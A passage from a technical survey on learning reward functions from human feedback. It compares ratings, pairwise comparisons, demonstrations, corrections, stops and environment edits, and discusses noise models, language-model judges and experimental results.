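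Two groups of five joined by a single pair are also a poor arrangement. If people spread their $n$ answers evenly over the 21 available pairs, the pair joining the groups gets $n/21$ comparisons, so any estimated difference across the groups has a variance of at least $21/(nI)$.

Shah and colleagues prove general versions of these results. With all pairs or a single reference item, the total squared error over $d$ items grows in proportion to $d^2/n$ in the worst case. With a chain or two barely connected groups, it grows at least as fast as $d^3/n$. They tested five patterns on Mechanical Turk, with 140 workers for each of three tasks. Comparing all pairs worked best and the chain worst, and the results generally agreed with the theory.

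This is consistent with the advice to fill a large gap with intermediate items, because the formulas for ten items assume that all comparisons are equally informative. A chain is wasteful when people could compare its ends just as easily, but it can be worthwhile when the ends are so unequal that comparing them directly would give almost no information.

### Larger projects don't favour either format

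It might seem that comparisons would fall behind when there are many items, since the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of items. They don't. Suppose people give $n$ answers about $d$ items. With ratings, each item gets $n/d$ of them, and with comparisons, people cover all pairs equally often. The variance of an estimated difference is then

$$\text{ratings: } \frac{2s^2 d}{n}, \qquad \text{comparisons: } \frac{d-1}{nI}$$

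Doubling the number of answers halves the average squared error for both ratings and comparisons. With many items, doubling the number of items roughly doubles the error for both. Error grows at a similar rate for comparisons because the program doesn't have to estimate every pair separately. An answer about A and B also helps to locate A relative to C if other comparisons link C to both.

The choice of format therefore depends on the noise in each answer and hardly at all on the size of the project. If each comparison has information of 0.197, the same number of ratings is equally useful when the rating error is about 1.1 for two items and 1.6 for a large set. The threshold is higher for the large set because most comparisons there bear only indirectly on the difference between any two given items.

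Shah and colleagues establish the same scaling for the Thurstone model, which is like the Bradley–Terry model but uses a bell curve for people's errors. They consider the average squared error per item when the program uses the best method and the items are as hard to estimate as possible. With scores it is $d\sigma_c^2/n$, where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the error in a score. With comparisons it lies between two bounds:

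$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n} \;\le\; \text{error} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma_o$ is the noise in a comparison, $B$ limits how far any item can be from the average, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The factor $\kappa$ is the probability of choosing correctly between the two most extreme items times the probability of choosing wrongly, so it shrinks as that choice becomes more lopsided.

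The bounds are too far apart for a designer to use them to decide when to switch formats. With $B = \sigma_o = 1$, $\kappa$ is about 0.022, and the upper bound is more than 500 million times the lower one. Shah and colleagues instead suggest trying both formats on a few questions with known answers and measuring the noise.

They also tested which format gives better estimates when a program combines several people's answers. For three of the tasks, they drew five people at random from each group, estimated all the quantities and repeated this 100 times. Comparisons gave a smaller squared error than scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). Scores were marginally better for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), the task where the two formats had the closest error rates in the 2014 data. Comparisons gave a better ordering of the items on all three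 tasks.

The result for distances calls for some caution. The estimates from scores had a rank correlation with the truth (Kendall's tau) of only 0.085, which means they put about 46% of pairs in the wrong order. That matches the error rate in the 2014 paper, but the 2015 paper gives an error rate of 20% with the same correlation. A few wild guesses could spoil an average of five people's scores in this way, but the mismatch may also come from whatever led to the change in the error rate.

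### Bias and drift

The errors discussed so far are random, so collecting more answers reduces them, but it doesn't reduce bias. Suppose a rater always scores shiny robots 0.5 too high and also makes random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging four ratings reduces the random error to 0.5, and with more than four, the bias is larger than the random error.

A rater's standards can also drift. If someone becomes stricter by 0.02 points with each item, equally good behaviour scores 2 points lower after 100 items, so a program could wrongly infer that later items are worse. Showing the items in random order prevents this error but turns the drift into extra noise. In a comparison, the person applies the same standard to both options, so a general shift cancels out.

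*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyses raters who distort the scale. In its setting, the agent sees a situation, takes one action and receives one reward, with no sequence of steps. A higher reward always gets a higher rating on average, but the gaps between ratings can differ from the gaps between rewards. In the main example, a reward of $r$ between 0 and 1 gets an average rating of $r^2$. Rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 then get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so a small random error can hide which is better.

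In the worst case, the loss from choosing the wrong action then shrinks only in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, even if the data cover every action. Halving the loss takes 16 times as many ratings, instead of the usual 4. When the data cover only some actions well, a standard cautious method can fail permanently. It lowers its estimate for actions with few ratings by an amount based on the variance of the errors. If extreme errors are more common than this penalty allows for, the method can keep choosing an action that a few extreme ratings made look good.

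Comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model avoid the slow rate, since the loss shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$. But that model includes no distortion at all, so Ji and colleagues also ask what happens if people compare items by the same distorted rewards they use for ratings. For a choice between two actions, they prove that the numbers of answers needed satisfy

$$\frac{n_{\text{rate}}}{n_{\text{pref}}} < 0.25\,\sigma^2$$

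where $\sigma$ describes the size of the random errors in ratings. By this formula, ratings need fewer answers whenever $\sigma$ is 2 or less, which is twice the length of the whole scale. The exact threshold is doubtful. For two nearly equal actions and bell-curve errors, the Fisher information gives a break-even point of 1, not 2.

More importantly, the result assumes very unreliable comparisons. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 1$, people choose the best possible action over the worst possible one only 73% of the time. With $\beta = 10$, they would almost never get that choice wrong, and the break-even point would drop to 0.1. The theorem shows that comparisons have no automatic advantage, but it doesn't show that ratings are better in practice. Ji and colleagues take the practical success of preference-based methods as a sign that people's comparisons contain less bias and noise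 than their ratings, but they don't measure bias or noise.

### The same experts, rating and comparing

Measuring how much information a rating carries relative to a comparison requires the same people to judge the same items in both ways. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique. The paintings fell into three categories, each judged by five experts. The experts rated each painting from 1 to 5 and compared pairs within a category.

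Experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Each expert gave only one rating per painting and quality but saw each painting in about 24 comparisons. The researchers report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgments was equalised.

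But no pair contained paintings from different categories, so the researchers needed the ratings to put all the scores on one scale. Paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on served as fixed points. With these fixed points, two methods of turning comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 gave results that differed by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.282 without them.

Agreement between experts doesn't prove that they are right, since they may share a bias. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by using answers with an intended order of quality. They used different prompts to have Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Practising lawyers then compared answers or scored them against a detailed list of criteria. Comparisons matched the intended order in 66.9% of cases and scores in 54.2%, and the comparisons took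 less than half as long.

If we treat each of these percentages as the accuracy of a yes-or-no answer about the order, a comparison carried about 0.084 bits and a pair of scores about 0.005 bits. The scores were sums of points for separate criteria, so the result may not hold when a lawyer gives a single overall score. It also depends on whether the prompts produced differences that lawyers would consider differences in quality.

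Comparisons aren't always faster. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged how well captions described images, and comparing saved no significant amount of time. A rating took only about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading the caption. The participants still agreed more when comparing, and found it more natural. The paper suggests that comparisons save more time when the judgment is harder, which fits the result for lawyers.

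### Language models as raters

Developers often use a language model instead of a person to give ratings or comparisons. Models have the same trouble with scales, sometimes in an extreme form. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that used only about 20 values to score responses and gave two responses the same score 67% of the time. When asked which response was better in each of 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 almost always chose one, and its choices recovered differences that its scores from 0 to 100 had hidden.

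For other tasks, the scores may be in the right order but too high or too low overall. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), comparisons lost their advantage over single scores once the analysis corrected for differences in score level between the methods. A developer in that situation could keep the single scores and recalibrate them against human scores.

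Comparisons also make model judges more sensitive to things that shouldn't matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had another model rewrite the less preferred response in each pair to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its content. The judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when they compared the two responses, but in only 9% when they scored each one separately.

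The judges also rated equally good responses as equal far more often when scoring them than when comparing them directly. In a test where a program could verify that both responses followed all the formatting instructions, the judges gave them identical scores 85–93% of the time. When they compared the same responses directly, they declared a tie only 2–7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties.

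Another of Tripathi and colleagues' tests suggests that scores can be more stable than comparisons and still respond to differences in quality. When one response broke some of the instructions, both scores and comparisons usually identified the better one. After a rewrite made the worse response more assertive, accuracy fell sharply for comparisons but hardly changed for scores. The tests used four open models from 2024 and covered only a few kinds of style, so newer judges may behave differently.

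More data can't correct a bias of this kind. Suppose a judge treats an assertive tone as worth an extra 1, but the assertive response is actually 0.5 worse than the alternative. With $\beta = 1$, the judge picks the assertive response 62% of the time. As a program collects more of these comparisons, it assigns a higher probability to the wrong order.

Forced choices can also make weak preferences look strong. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave competing responses nearly equal scores, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. When forced to choose, the same models still picked a winner, but they often picked a different one when asked again. The Bradley–Terry model predicts these reversals for nearly equal options, but a dataset with one verdict per pair can't show them, so the preference looks clear.

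Some judges are also more reliable than others. *Who can we trust?* (2026) combines several models and estimates how reliable each one's comparisons are. For nearly equal responses, a judge with $\beta = 2$ provides four times as much information per answer as a judge with $\beta = 1$, so counting their votes equally wastes some of that information.

A model's verdicts can contradict one another. Tripathi and colleagues found that a small Llama 3 judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 10.8% of samples, and a larger one did so in 7.6%. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards for the three responses are equal, so the program learns nothing about their order from the three answers.

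## Demonstrations, corrections, stops and other kinds of query

In the queries discussed so far, a person judges behaviour that the program chose to show. People can also perform the task themselves, push a robot off a bad course or switch it off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) interprets all of these acts as choices from a set of options, in which the person tends to pick one with a high return. The options are sometimes explicit, like two clips on a screen, but often they are implicit, as when someone switches a robot off instead of letting it carry on.

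### One formula for many kinds of answer

An option doesn't have to be a trajectory. A push or a sentence has no return of its own, so the program needs a rule that says which behaviour each option stands for. Jeon and colleagues call this rule the *grounding*, $\psi$. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options, the probability that a person picks $c$ is

$$P(c \mid R, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \psi(c)}[G(\tau)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \psi(c')}[G(\tau)]\right)}$$

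The formula uses an expectation because an option can stand for several trajectories. Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form by assuming that people settle for an option that is good enough. If a person's choices fall short of the best return by $\varepsilon$ on average, the formula gives the most random choice pattern with that shortfall, without any further assumption about the person. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means a larger $\beta$.

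In a **comparison**, the set contains two trajectories and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

In a **demonstration**, the set contains every trajectory the person could have shown. The robot has three complete trajectories, with returns of 3, 2 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, a person demonstrating the task would take the path 70.5% of the time, walk through the flowerbed 25.9% of the time and stay put 3.5% of the time.

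In a **correction**, the person pushes a moving robot arm, and the options are all the pushes they could have given. A push moves the arm at only one moment, so the grounding smoothly bends the rest of the planned motion to fit, keeping its start and end fixed. The equivalent on the robot's map would be dragging the robot from the flowerbed route onto the path.

In a **stop**, a person either presses the switch or does nothing. Pressing the switch represents the robot standing still until time runs out, and doing nothing represents the rest of its planned route. Everything before the stop is the same in both cases, so it cancels out of the comparison.

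The table shows what a program would learn from a person who makes no mistakes.

| What the person does | Options | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the path to the flowerbed route | The two routes | $R_B + R_C \ge R_A$ |
| Demonstrates the path | All three routes | $R_B + R_C \ge R_A$ and $R_B + R_C + R_G \ge 0$ |
| Pushes the robot from the flowerbed route onto the path | The two routes to the goal | $R_B + R_C \ge R_A$ |
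| Lets the robot carry on from A to G | Stop in A, or go on to G | $R_G \ge 0$ |
| With the goal closed, stops the robot before it enters A | Stay at S, or end in A | $R_A \le 0$ |

The learner can't infer anything about the goal from the comparison or the correction, because every option ends at the goal. It can from the demonstration, because the person could have stayed at S. From a stop, it can infer only whether the rest of the current plan is better than stopping. A person who could only stop the robot would let it walk through the flowerbed, since a return of 2 is better than the 0 from stopping, although the path would be better still.

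The grounding for stops also depends on what earns the reward. The robot earns rewards for entering squares, so it loses nothing by standing still. If it instead lost 3 for every moment in the flowerbed, the formula would keep subtracting 3 for as long as a stopped robot stood there. Someone who pressed the switch a second too late would then seem to want the robot to stand in the flowers.

Jeon and colleagues apply the same method to praise and punishment. Praise stands for what the robot did, and punishment for what the person expected it to do. With $\beta = 1$, a person would praise the flowerbed route 27% of the time if they expected the robot to take the path, and 88% of the time if they expected it to stay put. This is another way to model the finding that trainers' feedback depends on the learner's current policy.

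A reward learner can also use evidence that nobody meant to communicate. If a carpet lies across the shortest way to a door and nobody has walked on it, people have probably been avoiding it, and a robot can infer that it should too. A learner can also treat an engineer's reward formula as a choice among all the formulas the engineer might have written. It then uses the formula as evidence of what the engineer wants in the environments they had in mind, instead of applying it literally everywhere.

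### How an answer cuts down the possible rewards

Many programs model the reward as *linear in features*, meaning a weighted sum of things the program can measure. For the robot, the features could be the number of flowerbed squares it enters, the number of path squares it enters, and whether it reaches the goal. The unknown weights are $w_F$, $w_P$ and $w_G$, and their true values are −3, −1 and 5. Every possible reward is then a point in three-dimensional space.

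If a person prefers the path to the flowerbed route, then $2w_P - w_F \ge 0$. The weights that satisfy this lie on one side of a plane through the origin, so the answer rules out half of the weight space. A demonstration of the path rules out the same half and adds a second inequality, $2w_P + w_G \ge 0$. Together the two inequalities leave about 40% of the space. On a map with a million routes, one demonstration would supply 999,999 inequalities, although many would follow from others.

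A later comparison may remove much less than half of what is left. If its plane misses the remaining region altogether, the program already knows what the answer will be. In general, an answer from an errorless person keeps the weights $w$ for which

$$w \cdot \left(\Phi(\tau^{+}) - \Phi(\tau^{-})\right) \ge 0$$

where $\tau^{+}$ is the chosen behaviour, $\tau^{-}$ is an alternative and $\Phi$ lists a trajectory's total for each feature. With noise, the program doesn't rule out the other side of the plane but makes it less probable.

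### Rankings, grades and words

A ranking of several trajectories contains a comparison for every pair. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, model it as a series of choices in which the person picks each item from a set containing that item and everything below it. For the order path, flowerbed, staying put, the probability with $\beta = 1$ is

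$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^2 + e^0} \times \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0} = 0.705 \times 0.881 = 0.62$$

A ranking of three items can carry up to $\log_2 6$, or 2.6 bits, and a ranking of five can carry up to 6.9.

Brown and colleagues use the same idea to avoid a practical problem with demonstrations. The choice formula divides by a sum over every trajectory the person could have shown, which is impossible to compute for most robots. Their method, LEOPARD, instead assumes that a demonstration is better than the agent's own trajectories. It can also learn from a demonstration of what not to do, by ranking it below the agent's behaviour. That ranking can be wrong early in training. In a task where the agent can walk off a cliff, its own attempts were sometimes as bad as the negative demonstrations, so Brown and colleagues stopped ranking the attempts above them.

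Graded preferences, such as "slightly better" and "much better", give some information about how strong each preference is. Suppose a program applies the ordered logit from the section on ratings to the difference between two returns, with known cutpoints at −2, 0 and 2. The four answers run from "much worse" to "much better". When the true difference is 1, the Fisher information in one answer is 0.29, compared with 0.197 for a plain choice. When the difference is 3, the figures are 0.20 and 0.045. Grades therefore help most with lopsided pairs, where nearly everyone makes the same choice but people still vary in the grade they give. The advantage shrinks if the program also has to learn how large a difference each person calls "much" better or worse.

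People can use words to specify which aspect of the behaviour matters. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a person watches one trajectory and says something like "move farther from the stove". The program infers that this change would improve the trajectory, and that it would help more than changes the person didn't ask for, such as moving faster. A plain preference for a trajectory that is both faster and farther from the stove wouldn't show which change mattered more.

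The program first has to learn what the phrases mean. The researchers trained it on pairs of trajectories, each with a description of how the two differ. These descriptions don't have to express anyone's preferences. On new examples, the program matched the direction of the change to the phrase 85% of the time in one simulated robot task and 83% in another.

Instructions raise a further question, because many trajectories can satisfy the same sentence. "Avoid the flowerbed" fits both the path and staying put. Jeon and colleagues ground a sentence in the average return of all the trajectories that fit it. Suppose the person could also have said "stay where you are". An errorless person who says "avoid the flowerbed" then reveals that

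$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(G(\text{path}) + 0\right) \ge 0$$

The path must be at least as good as staying put, so the robot shouldn't obey the instruction by doing nothing. This follows from what the person chose not to say, not from the literal meaning of the instruction.

All these methods assume that the program already has the right features. A *feature trace* can teach it a new one. The person moves a robot from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above a laptop, to a place where it is weak, and the program learns a function whose value decreases along that path. The trace defines what "near the laptop" means but not how much it should count in the reward.

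### Do comparisons leave the least ambiguity?

In the long run, comparisons can narrow down the reward further than demonstrations, even though a single demonstration supplies many inequalities at once. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves this under certain conditions, including that the reward is linear in features and the person makes no mistakes. *Machine teaching* is the study of how a teacher who already knows the reward can convey it with the fewest examples.

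Let $H$ be the region of weights that fits unlimited feedback of one kind. The paper's three propositions state that

$$H_{\text{comparison}} \subsetneq H_{\text{demonstration}}, \qquad H_{\text{comparison}} \subsetneq H_{\text{correction}}, \qquad H_{\text{comparison}} \subsetneq H_{\text{stop}}$$

Each of the other kinds of feedback amounts to a comparison between two particular trajectories, so comparing every pair of trajectories gives all the same information and more. A demonstration, for example, shows that the best route beats the rest but doesn't rank the rest. Comparing the flowerbed with staying put adds the constraint $w_F + w_G \ge 0$, which reduces the remaining weights from 40% of the space to 20%. The robot doesn't need this extra information while the path is open, but if someone closes the path, the robot can use it to choose the flowerbed over staying put.

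The propositions rest on several assumptions, and the robot example shows what happens without them.

The first is that comparisons add information. Larian and colleagues assume this, and they note that for corrections it requires at least two starting states. In their model, a correction can turn a trajectory into any other with the same start. The robot always starts at S, so on its map unlimited corrections reveal exactly as much as unlimited comparisons. Real corrections are more limited, because a person pushing the robot can usually change its motion only into a similar one.

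The advantage of comparisons over demonstrations also depends on people making no mistakes. If the robot's demonstrator makes mistakes as the choice formula predicts, the frequency of each route reveals the differences between all three returns, as noisy comparisons would. The theorems of Skalse and colleagues lead to the same conclusion. Noisy demonstrations leave open potential shaping, $S'$-redistribution and the rewards of unreachable steps. With one starting state and no randomness, noisy comparisons of full trajectories leave the same ambiguity. Comparisons regain their advantage when there are several starting states, because people can compare runs that begin in different places, or when outcomes are random, because people can say which outcome they prefer.

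The proof for stops includes halted runs among the trajectories that people can compare. If people compare only the robot's three complete routes, their comparisons can't rule out a negative reward for the goal, but letting the robot continue from A does. For example, weights of 1 for the flowerbed, 1 for the path and −0.5 for the goal fit every errorless comparison of complete routes, yet a person with those weights would stop the robot in A.

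The most demanding assumption is that people compare every pair. A map with 20 forks in a row has about a million routes and 550 billion pairs. Even an efficient sorting method would need around 20 million answers to rank the routes. With only a few features, most of those answers would be redundant, but the program can't identify the redundant ones beforehand.

With a realistic number of answers, the order changes. Larian and colleagues simulated 1 to 20 random queries of each kind about one small grid with two features, repeating each setting 100 times. Demonstrations left the smallest region at every number of queries, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. Comparisons came close to demonstrations at 15 to 20 queries but didn't overtake them. Corrections and stops levelled off early because new answers kept cutting in similar directions. A demonstration and a comparison each count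 as one query here, although guiding a robot through a whole task can take a person far longer than choosing between two clips.

### Combining sources, and why one environment may not be enough

If no single kind of feedback determines the reward, an engineer can combine several. Skalse and colleagues show in Theorem 4.1 that combining two sources leaves less ambiguity than either alone if each distinguishes some pair of rewards that the other doesn't. A reward must fit the data from both sources, so two rewards remain indistinguishable exactly when neither source can distinguish them.

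Skalse and colleagues add that most sources appear to have similar kinds of ambiguity within a fixed environment. Noisy demonstrations and noisy comparisons of full routes on the robot's map are an example. Using both still gives a more precise estimate from limited data, but the flat reward fits both kinds of data equally well.

Data from other environments can help more. Larian and colleagues prove a version of this for linear rewards. The routes on the robot's original map differ in their features in only two independent directions. Adding any multiple of $u = (2, 1, -2)$ to the weights therefore changes none of the differences in return:

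$$(-3, -1, 5) + 2 \times (2, 1, -2) = (1, 1, 1)$$

The result is the flat reward. When the goal is closed, one run ends in the flowerbed and another stays at S, and they differ only in the flowerbed feature. A person with the true reward prefers to stay, so comparing these runs rules out the flat reward. Under the theorem, whenever a second environment can produce a difference in features that the first can't, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first but conflicts with feedback from the second.

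Adding environments doesn't always help, since copies of the same layout add nothing. Larian and colleagues' algorithm, HSCOT, first picks the layouts that together make the widest range of inequalities available, then picks queries within them. They tested it on two grid tasks, each with 50 layouts, 10 of them held out for testing. Rewards taught this way gave optimal behaviour on the unseen layouts of the first task and nearly optimal behaviour on those of the second, which contained lava. Randomly chosen queries did worse with the same budget. The algorithm needed 4 to 6 layouts on average for demonstrations and as many as 12 for stops.

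When the queries were random, the learner did better on the lava task with stops than with comparisons, an exception to the general order. Stops tended to occur just before the agent entered lava, the most important thing to learn about, while two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it. However, the algorithm chooses queries using the true reward, so the experiment shows how well a teacher could do but doesn't show how a learner would find the right queries.

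### Correcting the scene instead of the robot

A person can also change the environment in the middle of a task. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) replay a robot's motion unchanged while the person moves objects until the motion is acceptable.

Their reason is that pushing a robot changes many things at once. If someone pushes the robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the table's edge and from a cup beside the laptop, and its path gets longer. Any of these changes could be the reason for the push. If the person moves the laptop instead, the robot's speed, posture and path stay the same. Edits can also express wishes unrelated to the robot's motion, such as keeping the cup away from the laptop.

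For example, suppose a person digs up the flowerbed in A on the robot's map and lays a path there. The robot still moves from S through A to G, but its return under the true reward rises from 2 to 4. If the effort of digging doesn't matter, a person with the true reward would prefer the new scene 88% of the time. A person with the flat reward would choose at random, because both scenes would have the same return. The edit therefore distinguishes two rewards that no comparison of complete routes on the original map could. How often the person prefers the new scene, combined with noisy comparisons of those routes, determines all three weights.

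In the experiments, the program learned from feature traces in which either the robot or an object moved. The most informative test placed a cup next to a laptop, and the robot had to avoid only the laptop. When the traces showed the robot moving, every model learned to avoid the area around both objects. When they showed the laptop moving away, a model with built-in measurements of the robot's position relative to each object learned approximately the right area. Two models that had to learn these relations avoided too wide an area, and an older method with a less detailed description of the scene as input failed to link the feature to the laptop.

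The researchers made all the traces themselves, so the experiments don't show whether ordinary users would edit a scene as helpfully. An edit can also be ambiguous. Moving a laptop changes its distance from the robot, the cup and the table's edge, and the person may have meant to change any of these. The method also learns only what to avoid. Ngui and colleagues suggest that people could stop editing as soon as the scene becomes acceptable, which would help show how much the feature matters, but they leave this to future work.

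### Choosing the next question

If a program can ask several kinds of question, it can choose the one that it expects to learn the most from. Let $b(R)$ be the probability that the program currently gives to reward $R$. The *expected information gain* of a question with possible answers $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{R, c}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(c \mid R)}{\sum_{R'} b(R')\, P(c \mid R')}\right]$$

The numerator is the probability that a person with reward $R$ gives the answer, and the denominator is the probability of that answer averaged over the program's current distribution over rewards. The gain is high when different rewards lead to different answers. It is zero when every plausible reward predicts the same answers, or when the person would answer at random whatever the reward.

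Suppose the program has no information about how the person ranks the robot's three routes, so all six rankings are equally likely, and the person makes no mistakes. A comparison has two equally likely answers and yields 1 bit, while a demonstration has three and yields 1.58 bits, so the program should ask for a demonstration first. Once the person has demonstrated the path, a second demonstration would be identical and yield nothing, but a comparison between the flowerbed and staying put would yield the remaining 1 bit.

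Jeon and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. Their agent learned three weights for the colours of squares in 25-by-25 grids, using error-free simulated answers to up to ten questions. They averaged the results over 50 true rewards. Demonstrations were most informative at first but soon stopped helping, while comparisons continued to refine the estimate. Using both produced a more accurate reward than demonstrations alone, and reached that accuracy in fewer questions than comparisons alone.

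The program in this experiment picked the question that would leave the smallest set of possible rewards, rather than the one with the highest expected information gain. It scored demonstrations by the average size of the remaining set, but comparisons by the worst case. If a comparison would leave 80% of the rewards with probability 0.8 and 20% with probability 0.2, the average is 68% but the worst case is 80%. The worst-case score therefore made uneven comparisons look less useful than they were, which may have favoured demonstrations early on. The worked example suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on this, at least when people make no mistakes.

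Accounting for the time each query takes can reverse the order. If a demonstration takes twice as long as a comparison, the first demonstration yields only 0.79 bits in the time a comparison takes to yield 1 bit. Jeon and colleagues note that the program can take this time into account when it chooses which type of query to make.

When people can choose which kind of feedback to give, their choice also carries information. For example, someone who could push a robot but switches it off instead presumably thought that no available push would be good enough. Jeon and colleagues call this a *meta-choice* and model it with the same formula, using a separate parameter $\beta_0$ for how well people choose between kinds of feedback. They simulated a robot approaching lava, where every possible push would still lead through the lava. A program that accounted for the option to push assigned a higher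 probability to lava being bad than a program that accounted only for the stop.

### When the program misjudges the person

All these inferences depend on an assumed $\beta$ and an assumed set of options. When all the data come from one source, a wrong $\beta$ only rescales the reward, but it can do more harm when a program combines sources.

Suppose the robot's demonstrator is clumsy, with $\beta = 0.5$, but the program assumes $\beta = 1$. It then infers returns, relative to staying put, of 1.5 for the path and 1 for the flowerbed, which are in the right order but half their true values. Suppose the program also receives comparisons of single steps from a careful person whose $\beta$ is 1. These correctly show that entering the goal is worth 8 more than entering the flowerbed. The only weights that fit both sets of data are −3.5 for the flowerbed, −1.5 for a path square and 4.5 for the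 goal. If the robot is then moved to a map where the only route to the goal crosses four path squares, the route's true return is 1, but the program calculates −1.5 and keeps the robot at S. The comparisons alone would have given a correctly scaled reward, and the demonstrations alone a uniformly rescaled one.

With few answers, assuming too low a $\beta$ is usually safer than assuming too high a value. Suppose the program starts out treating it as equally likely that the path is better than the flowerbed by 1 or worse by 1. After one answer in favour of the path, a program that assumes $\beta = 1$ gives the path a 73% chance of being better, while one that assumes $\beta = 5$ gives it 99.3%. If the person's real $\beta$ is 1, the answer is wrong 27% of the time, and in those cases the second program will be almost certain of the wrong conclusion. If the assumed $\beta$ is too low, the program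 needs more answers than necessary to reach the same confidence.

Jeon and colleagues tested wrong values of $\beta_0$ in their simulation of meta-choice. If the simulated person chose between pushing and stopping at random, a program that assumed a deliberate choice learned a badly distorted reward. If the person chose with at least moderate care, the exact value of $\beta_0$ mattered little. They suggest that a program should stop inferring anything from the kind of feedback when there are signs that the person isn't choosing it carefully.

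A wrong set of options can be harder to notice. Suppose the demonstrator doesn't know that the path exists. They walk through the flowerbed 88% of the time and stay put the rest of the time. A program that assumes they could have taken the path treats every demonstration as a rejection of it. Each additional demonstration therefore lowers its estimate of the path's return and makes the error worse, and the robot learns to walk through the flowerbed.

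Leaving out an option the person had is less harmful under this formula. If the program overlooks the flowerbed and ignores any demonstration that uses it, the program learns nothing about that option. But the person still takes the path about 20 times as often as they stay put, so the program correctly infers that the path's return is 3 higher than that of staying put.

Explicit comparisons largely avoid the problem, because both options are on the screen. Jeon and colleagues describe a trade-off. An implicit set lets people search through far more options than anyone could show them, but the program has to guess which ones they considered.

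## Experiments on which query suits which task

A few experiments test several kinds of query on the same tasks, so their results are easier to compare than those of studies that test only one. Most of these experiments use simulated raters rather than people, and they nearly always collect ratings of segments or whole trajectories rather than single states.

### Robots that earn reward at every step

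Simulated locomotion is the most common test. A robot that learns to run or hop earns reward at every step, mostly for moving forward, so even a short clip shows how well it is doing.

Metz and colleagues used six of these robots, a robot arm and three driving tasks. For each task, a program gave 10,000 answers of each of six kinds, using segments of up to 50 steps:

- A rating scores a segment from 1 to 10, with the range of returns divided into ten equal parts.
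- A comparison picks the segment with the higher return, leaving out pairs that are nearly equal.
- A demonstration is a segment from a well-trained agent.
- A correction pairs a segment with a better one that a well-trained agent produced from the same starting point.
- A description gives the average reward of a group of similar states and actions.
- A descriptive preference says which of two such groups has the higher average reward.

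The researchers trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, used that model to train a new agent, and repeated this with five datasets. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the well-trained agents. In others, such as Swimmer and Ant, the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, although demonstrations did best in Swimmer.

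Descriptions are the closest thing in this experiment to ratings of single states, but each one averages the rewards of about 50 similar steps, since the 10,000 segments contain about 500,000 steps, sorted into 10,000 groups. A segment's return also combines about 50 rewards, but they come from consecutive steps that may have little in common. Grouping similar steps removes most of the credit assignment problem. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

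Comparisons lost less of their performance than ratings and descriptions when answers were scarce. But the researchers used the full dataset to set the rating boundaries and form the groups before they reduced the number of answers. A small project wouldn't have that much data, so the test gives only a rough estimate of how well each kind of feedback would work in one.

White and colleagues compared ratings with preferences on two other simulated robots, using 1,000 answers for Walker and 2,000 for Quadruped. Ratings with five or six classes beat preferences on Walker. On Quadruped, ratings with two or three classes beat preferences, but more classes made the results worse, possibly because of where the boundaries between the classes fell. The advantage of ratings therefore depended on the number of classes, which an engineer would have to choose without knowing the true reward.

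R4, the method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, avoids these boundaries. White and colleagues' method pulls the predicted return of every segment towards the middle of its class. Suppose the class "good" covers returns from 2 to 4 and contains three segments with true returns of 2.1, 3 and 3.9. Predicting 3 for all three would fit best, so the method can favour a wrong reward over the true one. R4 instead takes one segment from each class and penalises the reward model only if it puts them in the wrong order. If the ratings contain no errors, the true reward fits perfectly.

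Experiments on six locomotion tasks compared R4 with White and colleagues' method and three methods that learn from preferences. R4 learned significantly faster than all four methods on three tasks and reached significantly higher final returns on four tasks. Each method received the same number of answers, but a comparison involves two clips, so people using the preference methods would have had to watch twice as many.

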